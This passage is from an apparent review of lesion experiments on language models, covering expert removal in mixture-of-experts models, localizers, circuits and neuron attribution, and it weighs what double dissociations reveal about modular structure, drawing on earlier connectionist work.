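Many experts are redundant. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the most heavily weighted experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts typically lowered the probability of the correct next token by less than about 8%. In the last layer, removing two lowered it by about 14% and removing seven by about 35%.

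### Experts in simulated aphasia

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, replaced the weights of each OLMoE expert with random numbers, one expert at a time. Damaging 551 of the 1,024 experts lowered the model's score at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. Damaging 1,020 of them lowered its accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, though usually by very little.

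Four experts ranked among the 15 most important for both tests, and the researchers left these out of the larger lesions. They then damaged the top 10% of the experts that mattered for each test. The correlation between the model's and people's judgments of meaning fell from 0.57 to 0.11, and grammatical accuracy fell from 75.4% to 57.4% (chance is 50%). With larger semantic damage, the model wrote fluent but empty sentences about "the process of a process". After grammatical damage, it repeated the word "classic" five times in a row.

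These outputs look like two different aphasias, but Wang, Sun and colleagues report each lesion's effect only on the test it was meant to harm, so the lesion to meaning may have harmed grammar just as much. Noise from the random weights may also have affected the outputs. Damaging the same first-layer expert did the most harm on both tests, yet Engmann and colleagues found that removing most of the active experts in the first layer did little harm.

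In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared targeted lesions with random ones and included a similar model without experts. For each type of aphasia, they ranked the experts by how much each contributed when the model learned to imitate patients' transcripts. Damaging the top 2% lowered the model's score on a clinical language test more than damaging random experts did.

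In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion, whereas the two had similar effects in the model without experts. The researchers take this as a sign that experts separate the two impairments better. But they measured the effects with a single overall language score, which can show only that one lesion was more severe. Separate scores for comprehension and fluency could have revealed a dissociation, and tests outside language could have shown whether the damage was limited to language.

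### A test of six groups of experts

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether disabling experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights, also harmed related abilities. They chose six groups of 16 experts by how strongly the router favoured them for a language or subject, and recorded their predictions before disabling anything. A group counted as a module if disabling it did more harm than disabling 16 random experts, and harmed each related test at most a third as much as the group's own test.

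The figures below are rises in prediction error, in natural-log units. A rise of 0.69 halves the typical probability of the right token.

| Experts disabled | Own test | Worst-affected related test |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) |
| Programming | 0.49 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |

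Removing the sixth group, for general reasoning, had less effect than removing random experts. Once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error, only the Arabic group met their standard.

Arabic and Spanish show a double dissociation. Disabling the Arabic experts harmed Arabic more than disabling the Spanish experts did, and the reverse was true for Spanish. This pattern can occur even if neither group is a perfect module.

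The results for mathematics and programming depended on the measure. Disabling the mathematics experts seemed to leave general reasoning intact when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test of only 25 questions, a loss of four problems, and by 11 points on a general test of only 80 questions. Disabling the programming experts made program text harder to predict but did not change the model's score on 60 programming problems.

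The lesion may also have missed more specialized modules, because it disabled experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in another, so each group probably included experts with little relation to its subject.

### Heads and experts as candidate modules

The best-supported roles for attention heads are operations that apply to many kinds of text, such as copying the next token or carrying a representation of the task, while the best-supported role for a group of experts is processing one kind, Arabic. Salomone and colleagues suggest that a router can easily separate a language with its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, programming and general reasoning share computations.

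Removing experts also produces selective damage more easily than removing heads. Every head processes every token, so if removing a head harms only one task, the other tasks must not depend much on it. An expert processes only the tokens routed to it. Suppose two experts have identical weights, but one receives only Arabic and the other only Spanish. Removing them one at a time would produce a perfect double dissociation, even though both do the same thing. A researcher could check for this by routing Spanish tokens to the Arabic expert and seeing whether the model still handles them well.

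A single head may be too small a part to remove, because heads often work in groups, as the 30 heads in GPT-2 small did. A whole expert may be too large. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that the neurons most important for a subject such as medicine or mathematics were concentrated in certain experts, but that these experts also contained neurons important for other subjects. Disabling a whole expert would therefore damage performance in several subjects at once, even if its individual neurons were specialised.

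## Double dissociations between language and kinds of reasoning

A single neuron can be more specialised than the expert it belongs to in a mixture-of-experts model, so researchers looking for a split between language and reasoning have often studied neurons or similarly small units. The idea comes from neurology, where some people with severe aphasia have lost much of their grammar but can still do arithmetic. Brain scans also suggest that people use one network for language, another for demanding problems such as mathematics, and a third for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want).

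### Finding language units with a localizer

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) searched models for similar networks using a localizer, a method from brain research that compares activity in two conditions that differ mainly in the ability of interest. To find language units, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 words long. They counted each number in a layer's output vector as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to measure how reliably each unit was more active for sentences, and defined the top 1% as the model's language network.

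Setting these units to zero badly impaired the language of all ten models. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" before the lesion and "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after it. Zeroing an equal number of random units left its answer unchanged. Even a lesion of 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on language tests.

Results for other abilities were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues identified reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and theory-of-mind units by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or records. Lesions to the reasoning units impaired performance more on harder mathematics problems, as expected, in three of ten models. Lesions to the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in four of ten.

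None of this dissociates language from reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it will fail any task given in words. If they are right, a lesion might remove reasoning and spare language, but lesioning the whole language network could not remove language and spare reasoning.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the lesioned units form a language network. Some units in a language model are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity could easily select these outliers, and zeroing them would destroy language along with every other ability. The random lesions don't rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

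A t-value measures a difference relative to its variability, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value the same. This weakens the objection, because being an outlier would not be enough to put a unit in the top 1%. Outliers could still be among those units for other reasons. Testing the model again with the outliers left out of the lesion would show whether the objection is correct.

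### Comparing the circuits for different tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one task, and a good one should be sufficient for the task as well as necessary. To test sufficiency, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", but gave everything outside the circuit the activity it had on a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". They then measured

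faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the intact model's score on the task, m_0 is its score on the corrupted prompt and m_C is the score with only the circuit working normally. Suppose the score is the lead of "are" over "is" in logits. If the lead is 4 in the intact model, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 3 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

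The study used five models with two to eight billion weights and ten tasks. Five tasks were formal, testing whether the model gets the form of language right, as in verb agreement or the plurals of invented words. The other five were functional, using language to do something else, such as naming a capital or keeping track of which object is in which box.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits by their overlap and their cross-task faithfulness. Circuit overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another.

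| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 (the two directions) |

The circuits for two formal tasks overlap hardly more than a formal and a functional circuit do, so by this measure there is no single language network. Cross-task faithfulness separates formal from functional tasks better, and the separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from neurons. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends most on the most important connections.

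Still, the circuit for one formal task typically restored only 11% of another's performance, far less than we would expect if formal tasks shared a language system. Circuit size also affects the result, since some of the larger circuits, such as the one for naming categories ("roses are a type of flower"), performed many other tasks relatively well.

Every circuit included every feed-forward block in the model, and most of the connections shared by all tasks ran from one feed-forward block to another, at all depths. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" (MLP is another name for a feed-forward block). Removing it shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

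### How attribution patching finds neurons

Han and colleagues studied single neurons in the feed-forward blocks and found a much sharper division. They used 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Their six models had 24 to 123 billion weights, and the smallest was three times the size of Hanna and colleagues' largest.

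Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In a physical reasoning pair, a torch shines on charcoal in one prompt and on a steel blade in the other, and the model must choose between "absorbs" and "reflects".

The direct way to find the important neurons would be to replace each neuron's activation with its value from the other version and see how much the answer changes. With one to three million neurons per model, that would take far too many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

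attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the right answer's lead over the wrong one changes as the neuron's activation changes. The model processes each version once, and one backward pass then gives the gradient for every neuron. Here are three invented neurons in a verb agreement task.

| Neuron | Plural subject | Singular subject | Gradient | Attribution |
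|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects number and affects the verb | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Detects number but does not affect the verb | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but does not detect number | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The estimate is exact only if the lead changes linearly with the activation. Han and colleagues therefore checked it by actually lesioning the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

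### Losses within and between domains

Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. This gap appeared in every model.

| Domain | Own domain's neurons disrupted: loss in the domain | Own domain's neurons disrupted: loss elsewhere | Other domains' neurons disrupted: loss in the domain |
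|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning form a double dissociation. One lesion harms language but largely spares formal reasoning, and the other does the reverse, so a single shared resource can't explain the result. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker because the difference between social and other tasks was not statistically significant.

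The overall figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, because that domain's 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 combinations of a lesion and another task in the same domain. Weighting the four domains equally would give about 19 points. Some formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words, so we would expect them to share neurons.

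The size of the losses also depends on the kind of lesion. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value from the other version of the problem. This lesion, a dose of −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, removes the neuron's information and adds evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared it with mean ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Domain | Activation from the other version: own domain | Elsewhere | Mean ablation: own domain | Elsewhere |
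|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Mean ablation produces the same pattern, but the effects are much smaller. Without the chosen neurons' usual signals, the model scored only two to eight points lower in the matching domain. It must have been able to perform most of the task with other neurons, or to compensate for the missing signals.

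### How this fits with the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues expected any serious language lesion to stop a model from doing verbal tasks, yet Han and colleagues' language lesions barely affected reasoning. The two lesions are very different. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed up to 1% of the numbers passed between layers, chosen by comparing whole sentences with gibberish. Han and colleagues disrupted 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, chosen for narrow grammatical choices, such as "is" or "are", "this" or "these", and "himself" or "herself".

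A model can get these decisions wrong and still understand the question. Han and colleagues' result therefore separates some choices of grammar and wording from reasoning, but not language comprehension from reasoning. No lesion may be able to separate those two in a model that receives every problem as text.

They also give an example in ordinary writing, using a larger lesion that set 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons to zero. They asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made mistakes in grammar and word forms but reached the right physical conclusions. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but reached the wrong conclusions. This is the same double dissociation, though the example rests on one question.

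### Whether shared vocabulary explains the groups

Tasks in one domain tend to contain similar words, such as words for objects and materials in physical problems, or for people and feelings in social problems. The neurons might therefore be responding to the topic rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they repeated the search for neurons in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and can do the language tasks but not the others. A pair counted as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both versions, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% in language, 3% in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below chance because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. The neurons important for language differed from those important for reasoning, but the important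 neurons barely differed between the three kinds of reasoning.

The prompts alone therefore don't create the four groups. But GPT-2 is a weak control for topic, because it presumably represents word meanings less well than a model several hundred times its size. Its attributions for tasks it can't do may also be mostly noise. A better control would be a large model doing a different task on the same prompts, such as identifying their topic.

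Second, Han and colleagues asked whether prompt similarity could recover the four domains. They sorted the tasks into four clusters and scored how well these matched the domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clusters based on shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for sentence embeddings (vectors that capture a sentence's overall meaning) and 0.12 for the words alone.

They then used regression to test whether two tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The tasks did share more under every measure of similarity, but the estimated effect of sharing a domain was 0.14 after adjusting for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after adjusting for the three simpler measures. Similarity of meaning may therefore account for much of the grouping, though not all of it.

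### Changing the wording and the task separately

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can change the words without changing the sum. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this in five models with up to eight billion weights, using four tasks that vary the wording separately from what the model has to do. They found a circuit for each task in much the same way as Hanna and colleagues, mainly by keeping the 2.5% of connections that mattered most.

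| Task | Prompt contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Calculate in words | two times one plus three | five |
| Spell out | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
| Convert to symbols | two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 |

In the two models the paper presents in most detail, the circuits depended on the task rather than the vocabulary. The two calculation circuits overlapped relatively strongly, as did the two conversion circuits, but the circuits for calculating and spelling out had little in common, even though both tasks start from the same symbols. Arithmetic circuits also did poorly on three purely linguistic tasks, including verb agreement, and the circuits for those tasks did poorly on arithmetic.

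In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out could also calculate reasonably well. This could be because every circuit was given the same size, which leaves a simple task with connections it doesn't need. Kisako and colleagues also show results for Qwen3-8B when each circuit keeps only the connections needed for a faithfulness of 0.85. The conversion circuits then did much worse on other tasks, and the split between arithmetic and language became clearer.

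Kisako and colleagues also tried to choose language and arithmetic tasks that were as likely as possible to share a circuit. Both tasks involve nested structure. In "6 + 2 * 5", the 2 is grouped with the 5, much as an adjective is grouped with its noun in a sentence. They asked models which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence. The circuit for each task could not perform the other task.

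That is weaker evidence against shared grammar than it seems, because a model can use the structure of a sentence without being able to answer a question about it, as most speakers can. The circuit for calculating also did not fully solve the question about which part to calculate first, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that models don't work through sums in steps as people do. If so, the question about sums may not have used the mechanisms that models use for arithmetic.

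They also caution that two circuits with little overlap may still depend on each other, because a few shared connections can have a large effect on both. Some of the models also did poorly on the tasks. Qwen3-1.7B got only 43% of the verb agreement items right, so its circuit for that task may not mean much.

### Mathematics and theory of mind

Not every search has found separate kinds of reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) retested the localizers for mathematics and theory of mind on 11 language models and five models that also process images. They zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units or the bottom 1%.

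Lesioning the top units did no more harm than lesioning the controls. On a set of mathematics problems, lesioning the bottom units did significantly more harm. Lesioning the mathematics localizer's units also lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than lesioning the theory-of-mind localizer's units did, which is stronger evidence against separate systems.

The bottom units are an odd control. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by t-value, so the lowest-ranked ones responded more to easy sums than to hard ones. Those units may well be involved in arithmetic, so units with t-values near zero would have made a better comparison. This flaw doesn't vindicate the localizers, because lesioning the top units did no more harm than lesioning random ones either.

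The models in this study had 3 to 90 billion weights, so size alone probably doesn't explain why Han and colleagues found specialised neurons and Jamaa and colleagues did not. The difference more likely comes from how they chose units. A localizer picks units that are more active in one condition, whether or not they affect the answer. One example is the neuron in the earlier table that detects plurals but has no effect on the verb, which attribution patching gives a score of zero. A localizer's failure is therefore mainly evidence against the localizer, and only weak evidence against specialisation.

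In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) found that theory of mind failed together with pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. Scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68 across 48 models. The researchers then lesioned 20 models using eight localizers for theory of mind, built from a much larger set of stories than earlier studies had used. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units with t-values near zero.

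The lesions lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than the control lesions did. On the scale of the study's statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25, which was 0.06 more than the effect of the control lesions. The effect on pragmatics was 0.30, which was 0.07 more. Lesioning units that seemed unrelated to theory of mind would therefore have caused about three quarters of the drop in each ability.

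Tsvilodub and colleagues found an association between two social abilities but no clear dissociation from language. They found no credible drop on two language benchmarks after the lesions, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that language was spared. The difference between the losses in pragmatics and in language was not credible either.

The overlap between the two abilities may not be social. Two of the most effective localizers also lowered scores on entity tracking, the task of remembering which object is in which place. Many tests of theory of mind involve predicting where someone will look for an object that has moved, and a model that loses track of the object will fail them. Effects on reasoning by analogy were less consistent.

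Impairing two abilities with one lesion doesn't prove that they use the same units, because a lesion of 1% of the units may include separate units for each. Smaller lesions could help test this. If theory of mind and pragmatics were still impaired together however finely researchers divided the units, a shared mechanism would be the better explanation.

### What a lesion of 0.1% leaves untested

Han and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that some neurons are specialised, but it could hardly have found a mechanism that all the domains share, because their method looks for neurons whose activity differs between two versions of a problem. A neuron that signals that a question needs an answer would be equally active for "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so its attribution would be zero no matter how much the answer depended on it.

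The main lesion also misses activity that the versions share, because it replaces each activation with the value from the other version. Mean and zero ablation do remove that activity, but Han and colleagues applied them only to neurons they had already chosen by the difference between versions. Circuits found from pairs of prompts have a similar limitation, because a mechanism outside the circuit still runs on the corrupted prompt and supplies whatever the two prompts share.

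The search also covered only feed-forward neurons and scored them only at the last token before the answer, so it missed attention heads and much of the processing of the question. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit includes every feed-forward block. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding of separate neurons, since two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. Similarly, Li and Subramani's lesions were specific to one task only at the level of neurons.

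Even the chosen neurons show signs of being shared between tasks. Han and colleagues report an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,800 neurons, these figures correspond to about 410 and 105 shared neurons. Two sets drawn at random from the whole model would share about two. Important neurons cluster in the middle and late layers, which explains part of the excess but is unlikely to account for the fiftyfold difference seen even between domains.

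Larger lesions were also less selective, as the results for Qwen2.5-32B show.

| Neurons disrupted | Points lost in the same domain | Points lost in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking. The losses of 16.6 points in other domains could mean that the lower-ranked neurons serve many kinds of task, or that disrupting 5% of any model's neurons generally harms performance. Disrupting a random 5% from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations. If the random lesion lowered scores by only a point or two, the lower-ranked neurons would have to matter for several domains.

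A more direct test would target the neurons that rank in the top 0.1% for more than one domain, which Han and colleagues have already identified. Researchers could set these neurons to their average values and compare the drop in scores with the drop from doing the same to an equal number of specialised neurons. If altering a few hundred shared neurons lowered scores in all four domains, the models would have a common mechanism as well as specialised ones. If it did not, a common mechanism might still exist among neurons that respond alike to both versions of every problem, but finding them would require a different search method.

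## Whether a double dissociation shows separate parts

Disrupting one set of neurons can harm a language model's grammar and spare its formal reasoning, and disrupting another set can do the reverse. To infer separate parts from a double dissociation like this, a researcher needs three premises:

1. One lesion harms task A more than task B, and another harms B more than A.
2. The pattern is not an artefact, for example of chance or of one shared resource.
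3. The best explanation is that A and B depend on separate parts and that each lesion damaged one of them.

The conclusion is that A and B probably depend on separate parts. Psychologists have tested this reasoning on small neural networks they built. If a network shows a double dissociation but has no separate part for either task, the argument fails for that network.

### Extreme results among many random lesions

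Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, showed that random damage can produce a double dissociation. They trained a network to form the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of verbs. The same 200 hidden units handled regular forms such as "houses" and irregular ones such as "mice". They then lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections.

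The lesions were all the same size, but some harmed irregular nouns much more than regular verbs, and others did the reverse. A psychologist who saw only one damaged copy of each kind would report a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett argue that such cases are just the tails of a bell curve.

Small categories make these extremes more likely. The intact network handled only 20 irregular nouns correctly, so a lesion that happened to hit connections important for four of them would cut its score on irregular nouns by a fifth. Selecting the most striking cases adds to the problem. If the difference between the losses on two tasks averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the largest difference in each direction among 1,000 random lesions will typically be about 16 points.

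Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, got a similar result by damaging a single set of connections from the sounds of words to their meanings. Some damaged copies of the network did worse on concrete words and others did worse on abstract words, whether the lesion removed 10% of the connections or 80%.

Juola and Plunkett tested every word the network had learned, so these differences are not measurement errors. Each lesion hit connections that mattered more for some words than for others. But this doesn't show that the network has a part for irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett suggest that an arbitrary grouping of words could produce the same effect. A researcher can check for this by dividing the test questions at random into two groups and looking for double dissociations between them. If the random groups dissociate as strongly as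 the real tasks, the dissociation between the real tasks is not evidence that they depend on separate parts.

### Networks that are too small

In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater made a different criticism. They argued that apparent double dissociations in simple networks are artefacts of small scale, which disappear when the network is large enough to be fully distributed, meaning that many units help process every item.

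Bullinaria explains why size matters. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6, −5 and 2, which add up to 3. Removing the first changes the total to −3 and may reverse the unit's output. If 300 contributions of 0.01 make up the same total, removing any one of them hardly matters. In the first case, single units act as small modules, and a random lesion can destroy almost any item while sparing the rest. Bullinaria therefore recommends checking the ratio

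C = one unit's contribution / total of all contributions

Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in a network with 100. Bullinaria found that a network may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for learning its task.

Bullinaria and Chater trained networks on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which did not. When damaged, small networks sometimes lost the regular items and kept the irregular ones. Large networks showed only a single dissociation, in which damage harmed the irregular items more, whether the researchers removed units, removed connections, shrank the weights or added noise to them.

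The earlier simulations had not varied how often each item appeared in training. Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen, in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, repeated them with the frequencies of real English past-tense verbs, where irregular forms such as "went" can be very common. Even their networks with 600 hidden units occasionally lost the regular items but kept the exceptions after damage.

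Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 conclusion as well. He trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, with each irregular item appearing about 30 times as often as each regular one. Regularity protected the regular items from damage, and frequency protected the irregular ones. Both protections weakened as damage increased, but at different rates, which also depended on whether the lesion removed units or connections. With the right amounts of damage, one copy of the network did better on the frequent irregular items and another did better on the rare regular ones.

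This required a careful balance, but Bullinaria notes that language may supply it, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Facts and arithmetic could pose the same problem in a language model. A model has to learn each fact separately, much like an irregular verb, while sums follow rules. But the capital of France may appear in its training text far more often than the answer to any particular sum. A comparison of facts with arithmetic should therefore include common and rare examples of both.

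### Two pathways that both serve every word

Even a double dissociation that is not an artefact can mislead. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) analysed one in a network from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). The network was meant to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make mistakes of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. The patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. CAV, the only exception to this pattern known at the time, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. One explanation of the contrast between the patients is that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in different places.

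The network turned a word's letters into its meaning and then its meaning into sounds. It learned 40 words in pairs that differed by one letter, such as ROPE and ROLE. Each meaning was a pattern of features, such as "soft" or "has duration", chosen from a list of 98. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, because Plaut and Shallice assumed that concrete words have richer meanings.

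Two pathways produced the meaning. A direct pathway led from the letters through ten intermediate units to the features. A clean-up pathway led from the features to ten other units and back, and shifted a rough pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. The intact network read every word correctly. The table shows the average accuracy after 50 random lesions at each of two sites.

| Lesion | Concrete words | Abstract words |
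|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units cut | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections from features to clean-up units cut | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The second lesion unexpectedly produced an advantage for abstract words, similar to CAV's reading. This is unlikely to be due to chance because the results are averaged over 50 lesions. The crossover between the two lesions also rules out a single resource that helps with both kinds of word.

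Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, explain the result by the number of features each word has. A concrete word's many features often allow the clean-up pathway to correct the rough pattern that a damaged direct pathway produces. Abstract words get less of this help, so they depend more on the direct pathway. If the clean-up pathway is badly damaged, the network can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone, but it reads most concrete words less well. Milder damage to the clean-up pathway impaired reading of both kinds about equally.

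Each lesion in the table lowered accuracy by more than 45 percentage points on both kinds of word, so both kinds needed both pathways. The double dissociation correctly indicates that the network has two parts with different roles, but not what those roles are. A researcher who named each part after the kind of word its lesion affected most would get its role wrong.

Bullinaria thinks the dispute with Plaut is mainly about the word "module". The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it for systems that are innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. But the definition matters here, because if a module must be largely unnecessary for other abilities, the network has no module for either concrete or abstract words.

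### Blistered athletes and back-up strategies

In *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, Chater gives an example from sport. Throwing the javelin and putting the shot both use almost the whole body, but they put pressure on different parts of the hand. An athlete with blisters from too much javelin practice can no longer throw the javelin well but can still put the shot, and an athlete with blisters from putting the shot has the opposite problem. If bodies were invisible and we saw only the javelins and shots in flight, we might wrongly conclude that different motor systems produce the two throws.

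A double dissociation doesn't show how much two tasks share. They could share 99% of their machinery, and lesions to the other 1% could still separate them completely. The same limit applies to experiments that disrupt only 0.1% of a language model's neurons.

Chater's next example has no specialised parts. Suppose people normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a back-up strategy for a different injury.

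Language models also compensate for lost components, so compensation could produce a double dissociation in them. A researcher could test for this by holding the other components at their original outputs after each lesion, as Gong and colleagues did with their back-up attention heads. If the double dissociation disappeared, it would have come from compensation rather than from how the intact model does the tasks.

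### Training data and the kind of damage

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that which category of knowledge a lesion harms can depend on what the network has learned. They re-examined a model of object knowledge that Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used to try to explain a difference between two groups of patients. After brain inflammation caused by the herpes virus, people often lose more knowledge of living things than of artefacts such as tools. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, usually lose knowledge of both.

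Lambon Ralph and colleagues had attributed this to two kinds of damage. In their network, adding noise to the weights impaired naming of animals more than artefacts, while cutting connections impaired both. Guest and colleagues reproduced these results with the same training set. But when they used the training set from an earlier study of the same model, cutting connections impaired naming of artefacts more than animals.

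They traced the reversal to how often features occurred together within each category and how many features its members had on average. These properties played no direct role in a second network, which had learned routine sequences of actions. In that network, four kinds of damage had equivalent effects, and only shrinking all the weights had a different effect.

Guest and colleagues conclude that when different kinds of damage harm different categories, the regularities of the training data probably explain this more than the system's structure does. Comparisons between pruning and quantization therefore need caution. If one method harms knowledge more and the other harms reasoning more, the reason may be that the two abilities differ in the statistics of the text from which the model learned them.

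Comparisons between separately trained models are even less informative. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained versions of a single network on English past tenses. One version, which had lost 80% of its connections before training, learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. Another, which often missed the regular ending in its training examples, learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. Without either handicap, the same single network learned both kinds of verb perfectly. The two impaired versions had developed differently, so the contrast between them does not show how processing is divided within the normal network.

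### Davies's defence

Davies accepts that such networks show a double dissociation doesn't always imply separate modules, but denies that neuropsychologists assume it does. No science deduces its explanations from its data, and Davies notes that nobody dismisses reaction times for this reason. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain it better than the alternatives do. Small networks have provided more alternatives, and researchers have to compare the competing explanations using all the evidence.

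Plaut and Shallice's network predicts that a reader with damaged clean-up will tend to mistake words for similar-looking abstract ones, as the patient CAV did. It also predicts mistakes of meaning, but CAV made almost none. The network is therefore a serious alternative to the theory of separate stores, but one patient who only partly fits its predictions can't settle which is right.

Davies's defence gives weaker support for modules in language models than in people. Neuropsychologists assume that the mind is made of somewhat independent components, and use double dissociations to find out which ones. With language models, researchers are trying to establish whether such components exist at all.

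Suppose a particular double dissociation is four times as likely if two tasks rely on separate parts of a model as if they don't. A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the parts are separate should end up 80% confident, and one who starts out 10% confident should end up only 31% confident.

### Which objections apply to large language models

Juola and Plunkett's objection is the easiest to answer. They note that researchers can lesion the same network repeatedly until they can describe its average behaviour. With a language model, researchers can also choose the lesions in advance and test them on new questions, so that they don't just pick the most extreme results.

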